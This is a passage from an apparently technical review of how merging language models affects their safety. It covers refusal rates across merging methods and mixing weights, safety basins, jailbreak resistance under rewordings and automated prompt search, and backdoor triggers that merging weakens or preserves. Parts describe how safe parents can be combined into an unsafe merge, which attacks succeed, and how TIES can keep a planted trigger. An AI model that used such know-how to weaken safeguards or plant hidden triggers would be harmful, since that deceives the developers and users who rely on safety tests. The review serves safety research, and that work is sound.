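Ma and colleagues created the mathematics skill by fine-tuning each chat model on mathematics problems with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and then folds them into the model. The task vector is measured from the chat model, so it contains only what the mathematics training changed.

On Qwen and Llama, all 40 merges with this skill complied with fewer harmful requests than the unmerged model. On Mistral, all 20 complied with more. In the middle of the grid, the mathematics skill raised Mistral's compliance more than the uncensored model did. At a coefficient of 0.6, for example, the compliance rates were 65.0% and 59.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned model stays safe when merged with a harmless skill, but that almost any merge makes a weakly aligned model less safe. One likely reason is that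 a model that complies about half the time has many prompts near the steep middle of the logistic curve, where a small loss of margin changes the outcome.

The apparent improvement on Qwen and Llama is mostly an artefact of scoring. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which made up 13 of a random sample of 50. Its official rule counts a response to such a request as harmful only if a text-matching check finds that the model reproduced the original nearly word for word. Ma and colleagues instead used the same two classifiers for every request, and a classifier can mark an attempt at the passage as compliance even if the words are wrong. On copyright requests, the two classifiers together flagged 21% of responses from the starting models and their mathematics merges, while the official check flagged none.

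Most of the drop came from copyright requests, so it is not evidence that learning mathematics makes a model safer. The mathematics skill did not raise the overall rate on either model, but the fall in copyright scores could hide a small rise elsewhere.

A harmless skill can weaken refusals in a well-aligned model too. Ma and colleagues repeated the mathematics merge on three more chat models at a coefficient of 0.6. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% for Gemma-2-9B and went from 12% to 14% for Phi-4-mini, but it rose from 8% to 14% for Qwen2.5-14B, which is more than chance would explain with 400 requests. On the smaller Qwen model, a coding skill raised the rate only slightly, from 20% to 24%. A skill trained on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and helpful answers, raised it to 28%, although nothing in Alpaca is meant to remove refusals. All these rates are for plainly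 worded requests. When Ma and colleagues disguised the requests, some merged models that had looked safe complied with most of them.

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that all the merged models they tested complied with 0.0% of harmful requests when no attack was used. They fine-tuned six chat models, including the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, on each of five ordinary datasets of instructions, code and mathematics. They then merged the fine-tuned versions of each model in pairs, which gave ten merged models per starting model.

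This is a better test of whether losses accumulate than the mathematics merges, because each merged model contains two new task vectors instead of one. The result is reassuring for these pairs of skills, but a rate of zero doesn't show how much margin remains. Models that start well up the flat part of the logistic curve could go through several merges before a test on plain requests detected any loss.

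Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parent models do, and that nobody can test it on every possible input. Developers can also deliberately build parent models that each pass safety tests alone but produce a merged model that fails them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4% for such merged models.

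### Refusal in a single specialist

If the starting model has had no safety training, the merged model can get its refusals only from the parent that has. The simplest case is merging a chat model with its own untuned original. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes such merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the untuned model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. As that share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell and then levelled off near the untuned model's own score, between 43% and 60%.

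The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the untuned model, so it adds no new risk if the untuned model is already public. The measurements fit this claim for two models and one kind of harm. Averaging does not guarantee this, because an averaged model can be worse than both of its parents.

Merges in practice usually involve more specialists. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained five specialists from each of eight starting models, one each for mathematics, coding, following instructions, multilingual understanding and safety. Four of the starting models were untuned, and four were already tuned as chat models. They then combined each set of five specialists using eight merging methods. The safety specialists learned from about 350,000 examples. Most of the safety tests measured how often a model refused to answer.

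He and colleagues scored a merged model on each skill as a percentage of the matching specialist's score and averaged the five percentages. Merged models kept more of the specialists' performance when the specialists were made from a chat model. Plain averages of specialists made from the untuned Llama-3.2-3B kept 57.0%, while averages of those made from the chat version kept 94.4%. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81.1% and 88.6%. He and colleagues suggest that specialists made from a chat model share more of their training and so stay closer together in weight space. For refusals, another likely reason is that a chat model already refuses, so every specialist brings some refusal into the merge.

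The published averages can't show how much of this applies to safety, because a merged model that kept four skills perfectly and never refused anything would still score 80%. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) reports separate safety scores on the same four safety tests that He and colleagues used. Before the paper's own adjustment, merges based on the untuned Llama-3.2-3B averaged between 40% and 45% across seven merging methods, while merges based on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 74% and 80% across four. Scores therefore differed by about 30 points between the two starting models, but by no more than six between methods used on the same model. The chat model is also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training.

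The merging method mattered far more in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), a study of how long to train specialists that will later be merged. The researchers trained specialists in the same five areas from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, using 10,000 examples each. For each specialist, they found the training length that gave the lowest error on held-out examples, and saved versions at eight points between a quarter of that length and five times it. At each point they merged all five specialists using each of five methods and measured how often the merged model refused HarmBench requests. These are the refusal rates for the 4-billion-weight model at four of the eight points.

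| Merging method | A quarter of the best length | The best length | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Greedy soup | 22.5% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| DARE-TIES | 50.0% | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |

Simple averaging stayed at or below 25.5% at all eight points, while TIES reached 68.5%. TIES also peaked higher on the two smaller models, at 24.0% and 36.0%, compared with 8.5% and 12.5% for simple averaging. Every rate in the study is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests per test. If so, sampling error is around 3.5 points, so small changes along a row mean little, but the gaps between the top and bottom rows are real.

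Dilution is part of the reason. Averaging five specialists leaves a fifth of the safety update, whereas TIES can leave much more. Suppose safety training raised one weight by 10 units, and the other four training runs changed it by 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average change is 2. If TIES discards the four small changes before it averages, the merged model gets the full 10. Kozodoi and colleagues similarly think that refusal training produces a localised change in the weights, and that methods which discard small or conflicting entries preserve it.

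Greedy soup loses refusals for a different reason. It adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model becomes more accurate on held-out questions, so it may leave out the safety specialist. Hammoud and colleagues found the same weakness in coefficients tuned on subject questions alone.

TIES may not have preserved the specialist's refusals. Kozodoi and colleagues do not report how often the safety specialist refused by itself, or how often the starting model did. If the starting model already refused some requests, TIES may just have damaged those refusals less than averaging did. Results from the smallest model give some reason to suspect this. Its TIES merges refused between 15.5% and 24.0% of requests, with no clear trend as the specialists trained longer. If most of those refusals came from the safety specialist, the rate would probably have changed more.

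Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the loss barriers between pairs of specialists. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed moderate, below 0.35, even at five times the best training length. At that length, simple averaging reduced refusals to 6%. A low barrier is therefore poor evidence that a merged model still refuses.

How much refusal survives also depends on the other specialists in the merge. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for five specialists made from Llama-3.1-8B, alone and in pairs. One specialist refused 81.6% of HarmBench requests, and the other four refused between 33.1% and 45.0%. Merging the one that refused most with the one that did best on coding gave a refusal rate of 86.3%, higher than either parent's. Merging it with the one that did best on mathematics gave 54.1%, slightly below the parents' average of 59.1%.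 The coding and mathematics specialists had refused almost equally often on their own (33.1% and 36.6%), so a parent's own refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will affect a safety specialist in a merge.

### Refusal that displaces another skill

In the merges described so far, refusal was the skill at risk, but in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, refusal largely wiped out a classification skill. Both parents started as Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. One was trained on about 262,000 examples to refuse adversarial prompts, and the other was trained on 9,000 examples to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. Each parent had a weight of one half in every merge. The experimenters then retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

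| Model | Refusals, 262,000 examples | Correct ratings, 262,000 examples | Refusals, 9,000 examples | Correct ratings, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.4% |
| Rating parent | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Simple average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 58.8% | 10.5% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 69.2% | 0.4% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

With the larger refusal dataset, refusals survived every merge, but correct ratings fell from 77.0% to 12.9% or less (the 12.9% comes from a fourth method not in the table). Guessing among four levels would give about 25%, so the merged models had probably stopped producing usable ratings for most prompts. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, up from about 7% for the starting model.

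The refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the rating task vector. This favored it under TIES in particular, because TIES picks the sign with the greater total size at each weight. At weights where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES picked the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

The second set of merges only partly supports this explanation. Refusal training on a smaller dataset of 9,000 examples cut the number of large weight changes by a factor of about 40. The ratings still did not recover under simple averaging or TIES, which suggests that the size of the changes was not the only cause. DARE-TIES restored only 20.0% of the ratings, and refusals fell to 29.2%, almost exactly the starting model's rate of 28.7%. The smaller dataset had also produced a weaker refuser, so the experiment changed both the size of the update and the strength of the behaviour. The paper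 proposes separating the two by scaling the task vectors to equal length before merging.

### Why the results conflict

Studies differ widely in how safe they find the same parent model. Mistral-7B-Instruct was the most aligned parent in two of the three groups that Hammoud and colleagues merged in 2024, with 91.5% safe responses. Ma and colleagues used it as their weakly aligned model, and it complied with 48% of requests before any merging. The first study used version 0.2 and the second version 0.3, and the requests and judges also differed. The judges are probably not the main reason for the gap. Ma and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a later version of the only judge Hammoud and colleagues used, flags too many responses when used alone, which would have made Mistral look less safe in the 2024 study. More likely, the HarmBench requests draw more compliance from this model. A ten-point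 difference in safety is therefore informative within one study but may not be between studies.

Ma and colleagues also found that merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues found a gap of 51.5 points between simple averaging and TIES at three times the best training length. These findings are compatible because each merge in the first study added only one task vector to a starting model. With one vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same operation, so the difference of up to 2.6 points between their rates gives some idea of the noise. TIES also has no conflicting signs to resolve in this case, and DARE leaves the expected change unchanged. With five specialists, the methods differ in how much they shrink each update and in which update prevails at each weight, and most of the safety update can disappear.

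Studies with a single safety specialist also differ in how much refusal training they use relative to other training. Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists trained on equal numbers of examples, so the refusal specialist had a weight of one fifth in a simple average. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, it had a weight of one half and, in the first set of merges, 29 times as many training examples as the other specialist. Refusals survived simple averaging in these two-way merges but mostly disappeared in the five-way merges. DARE-TIES was among the best methods for keeping refusals in the five-way merges of the 4-billion-parameter model. It was also the best in the first set of two-way merges, but by far the worst in the second, after the refusal dataset had been reduced to 9,000 examples. Its effect on refusals depends on the updates it combines, so a safety ranking of merging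 methods based on one set of parent models may not hold for another.

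## Safety at intermediate mixing weights

Two parents define a whole line of possible merges, and experiments usually test only a few points on it. Write α for the share of the first parent, so that the merged weights are

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

and write R(α) for the merged model's risk. Testing the parents gives R(0) and R(1). Whether a developer can trust the values of α in between depends on the shape of the curve that joins them.

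### Shapes of the risk curve

A risk curve is *monotone* if the risk either never falls or never rises as α grows. It is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. A convex curve satisfies R(α) ≤ αR(1) + (1 − α)R(0), the middle standard for safety surviving a merge. A *threshold-like* curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep over a short stretch in between.

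The logistic function produces threshold-like curves. Suppose the margin between refusing and complying falls steadily from +6 in a safe parent to −6 in an unsafe one. When the unsafe parent makes up a quarter of the merge, the margin is +3 and the risk is 5%, far below the 25% weighted average of the parents' risks. At three quarters, the margin is −3 and the risk is 95%, far above the weighted average of 75%. The curve is therefore not convex, but a developer who accepts a risk of up to 5% can still use any share of the unsafe parent up to about a quarter.

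Convexity means something different for a set of weights, which is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. If the set of safe weights is convex, every average of two safe models is safe. This requires only that the risk between two points never exceeds the higher of their two risks, which is the weakest standard, and every monotone curve meets it. A risk curve that is not convex may just have a steep slope, but if the set of safe weights is not convex, some merge of two safe models is unsafe.

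### A gap between two safe parents

Two weights are enough to produce such a gap if the parents' signs are opposite, as in the swapped-units network. Suppose a model's refusal strength is the product u·v, where u sets how an early layer flags a harmful request and v sets how a later layer responds to the flag. One parent has weights (2, 2). The other has (−2, −2), so its flag is negative and its later layer refuses when it receives a negative flag. Both score 4. In the merge, both weights equal 4α − 2, and the refusal strength is

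(4α − 2)² = 4(2α − 1)².

| Share of the first parent, α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strength | 4 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 1.44 | 4 |

If refusal needs a strength of at least 1, the merged model fails to refuse for every α between 0.25 and 0.75. The refusal strength curve is convex, so strength can drop at intermediate weights. Convexity would help if the curve measured risk, because it limits how high a curve can rise between its endpoints.

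A developer who tested shares of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would find four safe models and miss a gap that covers half the line. Testing the midpoint would reveal the gap, but only because these parents are mirror images. If the second parent were at (−6, −6), with a strength of 36, the equal-share merge would score 4, the same as the first parent. The midpoint test would then miss the gap, which would lie between 0.625 and 0.875.

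Tests can miss an unsafe range of the mixing weight α if it is narrower than the spacing between them. Ruling out such ranges requires a limit on how fast the risk can change. If the risk changes by at most L percentage points per unit of α, and two tests a distance h apart both give a risk of r, the risk between them is at most r + Lh/2. With r = 1%, a safety threshold of 5% and L = 100, tests 0.08 apart would be close enough. Steeper curves need more tests, and some measured curves are much steeper than this.

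### Between a safe model and a less safe one

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* merged chat models with their untuned originals at nine mixing weights per pair. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, and lower scores are safer on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

| Share of the tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
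| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss comes in the last tenth of the line between the parents. Mixing in 10% of the untuned Gemma lowers the toxicity score by 28 points, while a straight line would predict a drop of 4. Gemma's ability to follow instructions hardly changes over the same stretch, from 77.1% to 76.2%. If risk can change as fast as this score did, the developer in the earlier example would need to test mixing weights less than 0.03 apart.

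Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 at a share of zero and at the next three shares tested. Four different models are unlikely to be equally toxic, so the test had probably reached a floor. All nine Qwen merges score between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the untuned model, which contradicts the paper's argument that a merge is never less safe than its untuned parent. However, differences this small may be noise, which could affect all nine merges in the same way because they faced the same test questions.

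Hazardous knowledge changes little, but it is slightly higher at intermediate weights than in either parent. Every Gemma merge scores above both parents on WMDP, by up to 2.4 points over the tuned parent. Gemma merges also beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, where they reach 44.3% against the parents' 42.4% and 39.8%. The small rise in hazardous knowledge may be part of a general improvement.

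*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports smoother curves from interpolating between aligned chat models and versions fine-tuned on harmless tasks. The study used three chat models and four tasks: reasoning, medical advice, coding and calling software tools. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every case. Task skill and attack success rate traded off smoothly as the share of the fine-tuned model varied, and many merges kept the new skill with an attack success rate close to the aligned model's. The slope may be gentler because an aligned model and its fine-tuned version are much closer in training than a chat model and its untuned original.

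Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, varied the share of a safety specialist in a multilingual merge. Both parent models came from Aya 23 8B, which its developers had not optimised for safety. One parent, the safety specialist, was trained only on safety examples, and the other only on general ones. As the specialist's share grew, the merged model gave fewer harmful responses but did worse on general tasks. Aakanksha and colleagues report that a share of 0.3 was enough to beat a single model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data.

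The paper's main results do not fit that figure, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the exact share. Simple averaging cut harmful responses by 49.1% relative to Aya 23 when the parents learned by imitation, and by 48.6% when they learned by preference optimisation. The models trained on mixed data cut them by 56.6% and 54.7%, respectively. The lowest share above zero in the search was 0.3, so if the ablation applied to these merges, all of them should have beaten the mixed-data models.

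These figures are averages over six languages, and the results differed considerably between them. The table gives the reductions in harmful responses for three of these languages when the parent models were trained by imitation.

| Language | General parent | Safety specialist | Linear merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 46.8% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| Spanish | 32.3% | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| English | 58.5% | 72.7% | 58.2% |

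The merge was safer than both parents in Hindi, but in English it was no safer than the parent without safety training. A coefficient that works in one language may therefore be a poor choice in another.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

Some behaviours appear abruptly as the mixing weight changes. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, merged two models with 671 billion weights each: DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length first. They started each response with the marker that opens R1's reasoning and counted how often the model produced the closing marker. Merges usually produced it when R1's share was at least 0.504, and generally did not below that. Scores on mathematics and conversation tests improved gradually over the same range, and all the merges worked.

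This experiment shows that behaviour can change sharply even when test scores change smoothly, though it did not measure safety. A developer who tracked only the merged models' skills would have had no warning of the switch at 0.504.

The share at which the switch happens can also vary with the kind of prompt. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B's direct and reasoning versions had equal shares, the merged model reasoned explicitly in 83% of its responses to school-level problems and 50% of its responses to the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong students. For a merge of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figures were 71% and 0%.

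An average over many prompts can hide such switches. Suppose a merged model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts up to some value of α and complies above it, and these switching points are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The attack success rate for the whole test then rises in a straight line, although the response to each prompt changes abruptly. An average can also hide gaps. If both parents refuse every prompt, but each prompt has an unsafe gap 0.05 wide in a different place, the merged model complies with about 5% of the prompts at almost any α, and the developer sees a slightly unsafe model throughout instead of a gap. Recording which prompts the model complies with at each α would reveal the switches and gaps.

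### Safety basins

Merging moves along one line through weight space, but an aligned model's weights can change in any direction. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested other directions by adding random changes to the weights of four open chat models. They scaled each change to the norm of each layer's weights, up to half that norm. At each step, they sent 80 harmful requests and searched the responses for refusal phrases.

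Each model kept refusing near its original weights, then stopped almost at once beyond some distance. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals held steady a *safety basin*. Scores on knowledge questions, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Llama-2-7B-chat's compliance averaged about 15% over the whole range of changes, excluding perturbed models that complied with every request. A basin also appeared on the line from the untuned Llama-2 to the chat version, near the chat end. Gemma's toxicity scores show no basin as wide as a tenth of the line.

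A wide safety basin in random directions is weak evidence that merges are safe, because task vectors are not random. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, and its compliance with 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. *AsFT* (2025) describes the safe region as narrow, with weights able to move much further along the direction of alignment training than along a harmful one. The classification parent in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* lost nearly all its refusals, even though its weights had barely moved from the starting model's.

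Even two parents in the same basin can have an unsafe average. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines a basin as the connected region of weights around an aligned model where the attack success rate stays below a threshold. A safe path joins any two points in a basin, but the path may be curved. The earlier example shows this if u and v are arrows in a plane instead of numbers, and refusal strength is their dot product. Both arrows have length 2, and they point east in one parent and west in the other. Turning the two arrows together from east to west keeps refusal strength at 4, so the parents share a basin. But at the midpoint of the straight line between the parents, both arrows have length zero, so refusal strength is zero.

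Parents that have already been fine-tuned further may also tolerate less change to their weights before they become unsafe. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies Peng and colleagues' basin score, which runs from 0 to 100, to four fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. The best of them, which used the paper's own method for restoring safety, scored 56.1. Llama-2-7B-chat had scored 85.3 without further fine-tuning, but it is a different model and the tests may also have differed.

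### Fitting a surface to many mixtures

With eight parents, a grid of coefficients quickly becomes too large to test. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, tried to replace it with a formula. They collected eight specialists in instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety for each of two starting models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested each specialist alone and each equal-share pair, 36 models in all, and fitted a quadratic surface through the 36 average scores. For two parents with scores M₁ and M₂ and an equal-share merge that scores M₁₂, the prediction when the first parent has share α is

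α(2α − 1)M₁ + (1 − α)(1 − 2α)M₂ + 4α(1 − α)M₁₂.

Jeong and colleagues tested the surface's predictions on 150 random mixtures of all eight specialists. The table shows how far the predictions were from the measured scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions put the mixtures in the same order as the measured scores.

| Score | Gemma, mean error | Gemma, rank correlation | Llama, mean error | Llama, rank correlation |
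|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five skills | 1.9 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Refusals of HarmBench requests | 9.2 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 0.95 |

The surface ranked mixtures by safety very well but predicted their level of safety much less accurately. For the Gemma mixture it rated best, it predicted a refusal rate of 96.0%, but the merged model's actual rate was 84.4%. One likely reason is that the surface is quadratic, so it bends in only one direction along any line and cannot fully match a threshold-like curve, which bends both ways. The surface is useful for choosing which mixtures to test, but it cannot replace testing them for safety.

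The best predicted mixtures used only two or three of the eight specialists. Gemma's was 45% the official chat model, 29% another instruction specialist and 26% the safety specialist. Llama's was 70% the official chat model and 30% the safety specialist. With equal shares of all eight specialists, the merged Gemma model refused only 43.8% of HarmBench requests, and the merged Llama model only 21.9%.

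### Dips between two parents that refuse

The Llama mixture lies on a line between two parent models that both refuse many harmful requests, so it is a direct test of whether safety drops between them. The table gives refusal rates on HarmBench, which Jeong and colleagues used to choose the mixture, and on WildGuardTest, which they held out.

| Share of the chat model | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
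|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety specialist) | 54.7% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 75.2% |
| 1 (chat model) | 71.6% | 78.9% |

Neither test shows a dip in safety. On HarmBench, both merges refuse more often than either parent. On WildGuardTest, refusals rise steadily with the chat model's share, and the merges are safer than the weighted average of their parents but not safer than the chat model. So the shape of the curve depends on the test, even for the same four models. The 70% merge also refused 16.3% of harmless prompts, so part of its safety score may come from a general tendency to refuse. With only two merges, most intermediate weights remain untested.

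Safety did dip slightly when the coefficients added up to more than one. Jeong and colleagues multiplied both coefficients of the Llama mixture by a common factor. HarmBench refusals fell from 81.2% at a factor of 1 to 73.4% at 2, then returned to 81.6% at 3. But at 3 the model solved fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, so refusals recovered only once the model was broken.

Peng and colleagues found a clearer case in Vicuna-7B-v1.3, a chat model based on the first Llama. Without its system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, the model was less safe than versions whose weights had been shifted slightly in either direction. For at least some safety thresholds, then, the original model would count as unsafe while versions on both sides of it counted as safe. These versions were made by random changes to the weights, though, not by separate training.

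An attacker who tuned prompts to a published merge might also break it even if both parents resisted those prompts, because an attack can depend on a model's exact weights. Peng and colleagues tried six adversarial prompts that others had built to break Llama-2-7B-chat. Four worked on the original model, but small random changes to its weights made the attacks much less successful. Six prompts are too few to show how common such failures would be in merges.

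The evidence for a deep gap between two separately trained, safe parents is still mostly theoretical, while several sweeps show safety falling, smoothly or suddenly, as the mix moves towards a less safe model. Common ancestry is one reason to expect gaps to be rare. In the product example, the positive pairs (u, v) with a product of at least 1 form a convex set, so any weighted average of two such pairs also has a product of at least 1. Two parents fine-tuned from (2, 2) to (2.4, 1.8) and (1.7, 2.5) have strengths of 4.32 and 4.25, and their equal-share merge has 4.41. A gap here requires parents on opposite sides of zero, which is more plausible when each learned to refuse separately from an untuned model. A few tests at convenient coefficients are least reassuring for merges of such parents.

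## Safety properties other than refusal

The refusal rates discussed so far come mostly from plainly worded requests. A developer may also want to know whether a merged model resists disguised requests, responds to hidden triggers, still has knowledge that was meant to be removed from one parent, or repeats text from its training data. A merge can improve some of these properties and worsen others, so a good refusal score is little evidence about the rest.

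Much of the difference comes from where each property is stored. If n parents descend from the same starting model θ₀, their equal-share average is

θ(merged) = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n.

The averaged model contains all of the starting model but only 1/n of each task vector. Averaging should therefore keep what all the parents inherited from the starting model and weaken what only one of them learned. This rule is rough, because a model's behaviour is not linear in its weights, but it fits much of the evidence.

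### Resistance to attack

Ma and colleagues measured how often merged models comply with harmful requests, both when asked plainly and under attack. Besides the fixed HarmBench prompts, they used an automated search that tailors prompts to each model and six rewordings that are the same for every model. They ran the attacks on 50 randomly chosen requests and again counted a success only when both judges called the response unsafe.

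The mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had both looked safe on plain requests. Under the stock rewordings, the Qwen merges complied with 66% to 76% of requests and the Llama merges with 22% to 24%. A merged Gemma-2-9B complied with 2% of plain requests and 60% of reworded ones.

These gaps are between two kinds of prompt. Measuring the effect of merging requires comparing each merged model with its unmerged original under the same attack, as the table does for mathematics merges at a coefficient of 0.6.

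| Model | Plain, unmerged | Plain, merged | Reworded, unmerged | Reworded, merged | Search, unmerged | Search, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% | 0% | 4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 28% | 32% |

Before merging, Gemma already complied with 64% of reworded requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 76%. Their merges were no more vulnerable to rewording than the models they came from. The one sizeable rise, from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-14B, was eight requests out of 50 and could be chance. That merge was also less vulnerable to the search attack than the original model. So the merged models mostly inherited their weakness from the starting model, which enters the merge in full, and learning mathematics did not fix it.

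Ma and colleagues had suspected that merging might do worse damage, preserving a model's opening refusals while weakening any resistance behind them, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Their results for harmless skills show little sign of this. But merging in an unsafe parent can remove much of the resistance a model already had. Adding an uncensored task vector to Phi-4-mini raised its compliance with reworded requests from 16% to 72%. Gemma already complied with many of these requests, and a similar merge left its rate about the same, at 58%.

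The choice of attack also changes which models look weak. The stock rewordings succeeded against Gemma most of the time, while the search attack almost never did. Against Phi-4-mini, the search attack did better than the rewordings. For the merged Qwen2.5-7B, one of the six rewordings succeeded on 74% of requests. The full set scored slightly lower because an imperfect automatic rule chose which of the six responses to score. A fixed test that included that single rewording would have exposed the weakness without any search.

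The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama was more robust. When Ma and colleagues ran the search for five times as long, it succeeded on 40% of requests to the mathematics merges of Qwen, while the rate for those of Llama stayed at 12%. A third attack, which used another language model as the attacker, succeeded on 16% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

With only 50 requests, the individual rates are imprecise; the 95% interval for the merged Qwen's 28% runs from 17% to 42%. The three additional models were tested with only one harmless skill at one coefficient, and none of the models had more than 14 billion weights. A stronger attacker would probably have done better against all of them. Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to claim a general gap between plain and searched prompts only if it averaged more than 15 percentage points. It averaged 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B but 3 on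 Llama and 1 on Mistral, so they concluded only that refusing plain requests does not predict resistance to attack.

### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, so tests without the trigger miss it. If only one parent has learned the backdoor, averaging should weaken it, just as averaging weakens the refusals of a lone safety specialist.

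Averaging with one clean model may do little to stop a trigger, while averaging with several can make it mostly useless. Suppose a model has a margin of −3 for the planted response, so it gives that response 5% of the time without the trigger. The trigger adds 9 to the margin, which makes the response almost certain. Averaging with one clean model leaves half of the trigger's effect, so the margin is +1.5 and the trigger succeeds 82% of the time. With five clean models, a sixth of the effect remains, so the margin is −1.5 and the success rate falls to 18%.

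Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging as a cure for backdoors. They trained versions of BERT, a small, older language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. Five versions had each learned a different trigger for the label "negative". They averaged each of these five with a clean model, and then averaged all five with the clean model. The table shows how often each trigger worked and how often the clean model gave the same wrong label to the altered reviews.

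| Trigger | Affected model alone | Average with one clean model | Average of all six | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| B | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| C | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| D | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| E | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column shows that some alterations confuse even a model that has never seen the trigger, so most of the successes remaining in the six-way averages are probably ordinary mistakes. Averaging only the five affected models, without the clean one, made little difference, with rates between 4.0% and 48.6%. No two of the five shared a trigger, so each acted as a clean model for the other four. The merged models labelled unaltered reviews correctly about 93% of the time, about as often as the models they were made from.

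Later results for larger language models are similar. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a clean model on a tenth of the original data and merged it with a backdoored one. On film reviews, they tested five kinds of trigger in each of three models: GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and a DeepSeek reasoning model. The triggers worked 57% to 100% of the time before merging and at most 9.1% of the time afterwards. On a task of labelling emotions in short messages, one kind of trigger worked 75% to 100% of the time before merging and 2% to 13% afterwards. Merging with one clean model reduced the triggers' success rate much more than in the 2024 study, although the models, triggers and merging method all differed.

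Triggers for harmful chat responses were sometimes harder to remove. One trigger worked 38% of the time in Llama-2 before merging. When Chen and colleagues compared merging methods, it still worked 10.5% of the time after linear averaging and 36.5% after TIES. Whatever helped TIES preserve a specialist's refusals in some five-way merges could also help it preserve a planted behaviour.

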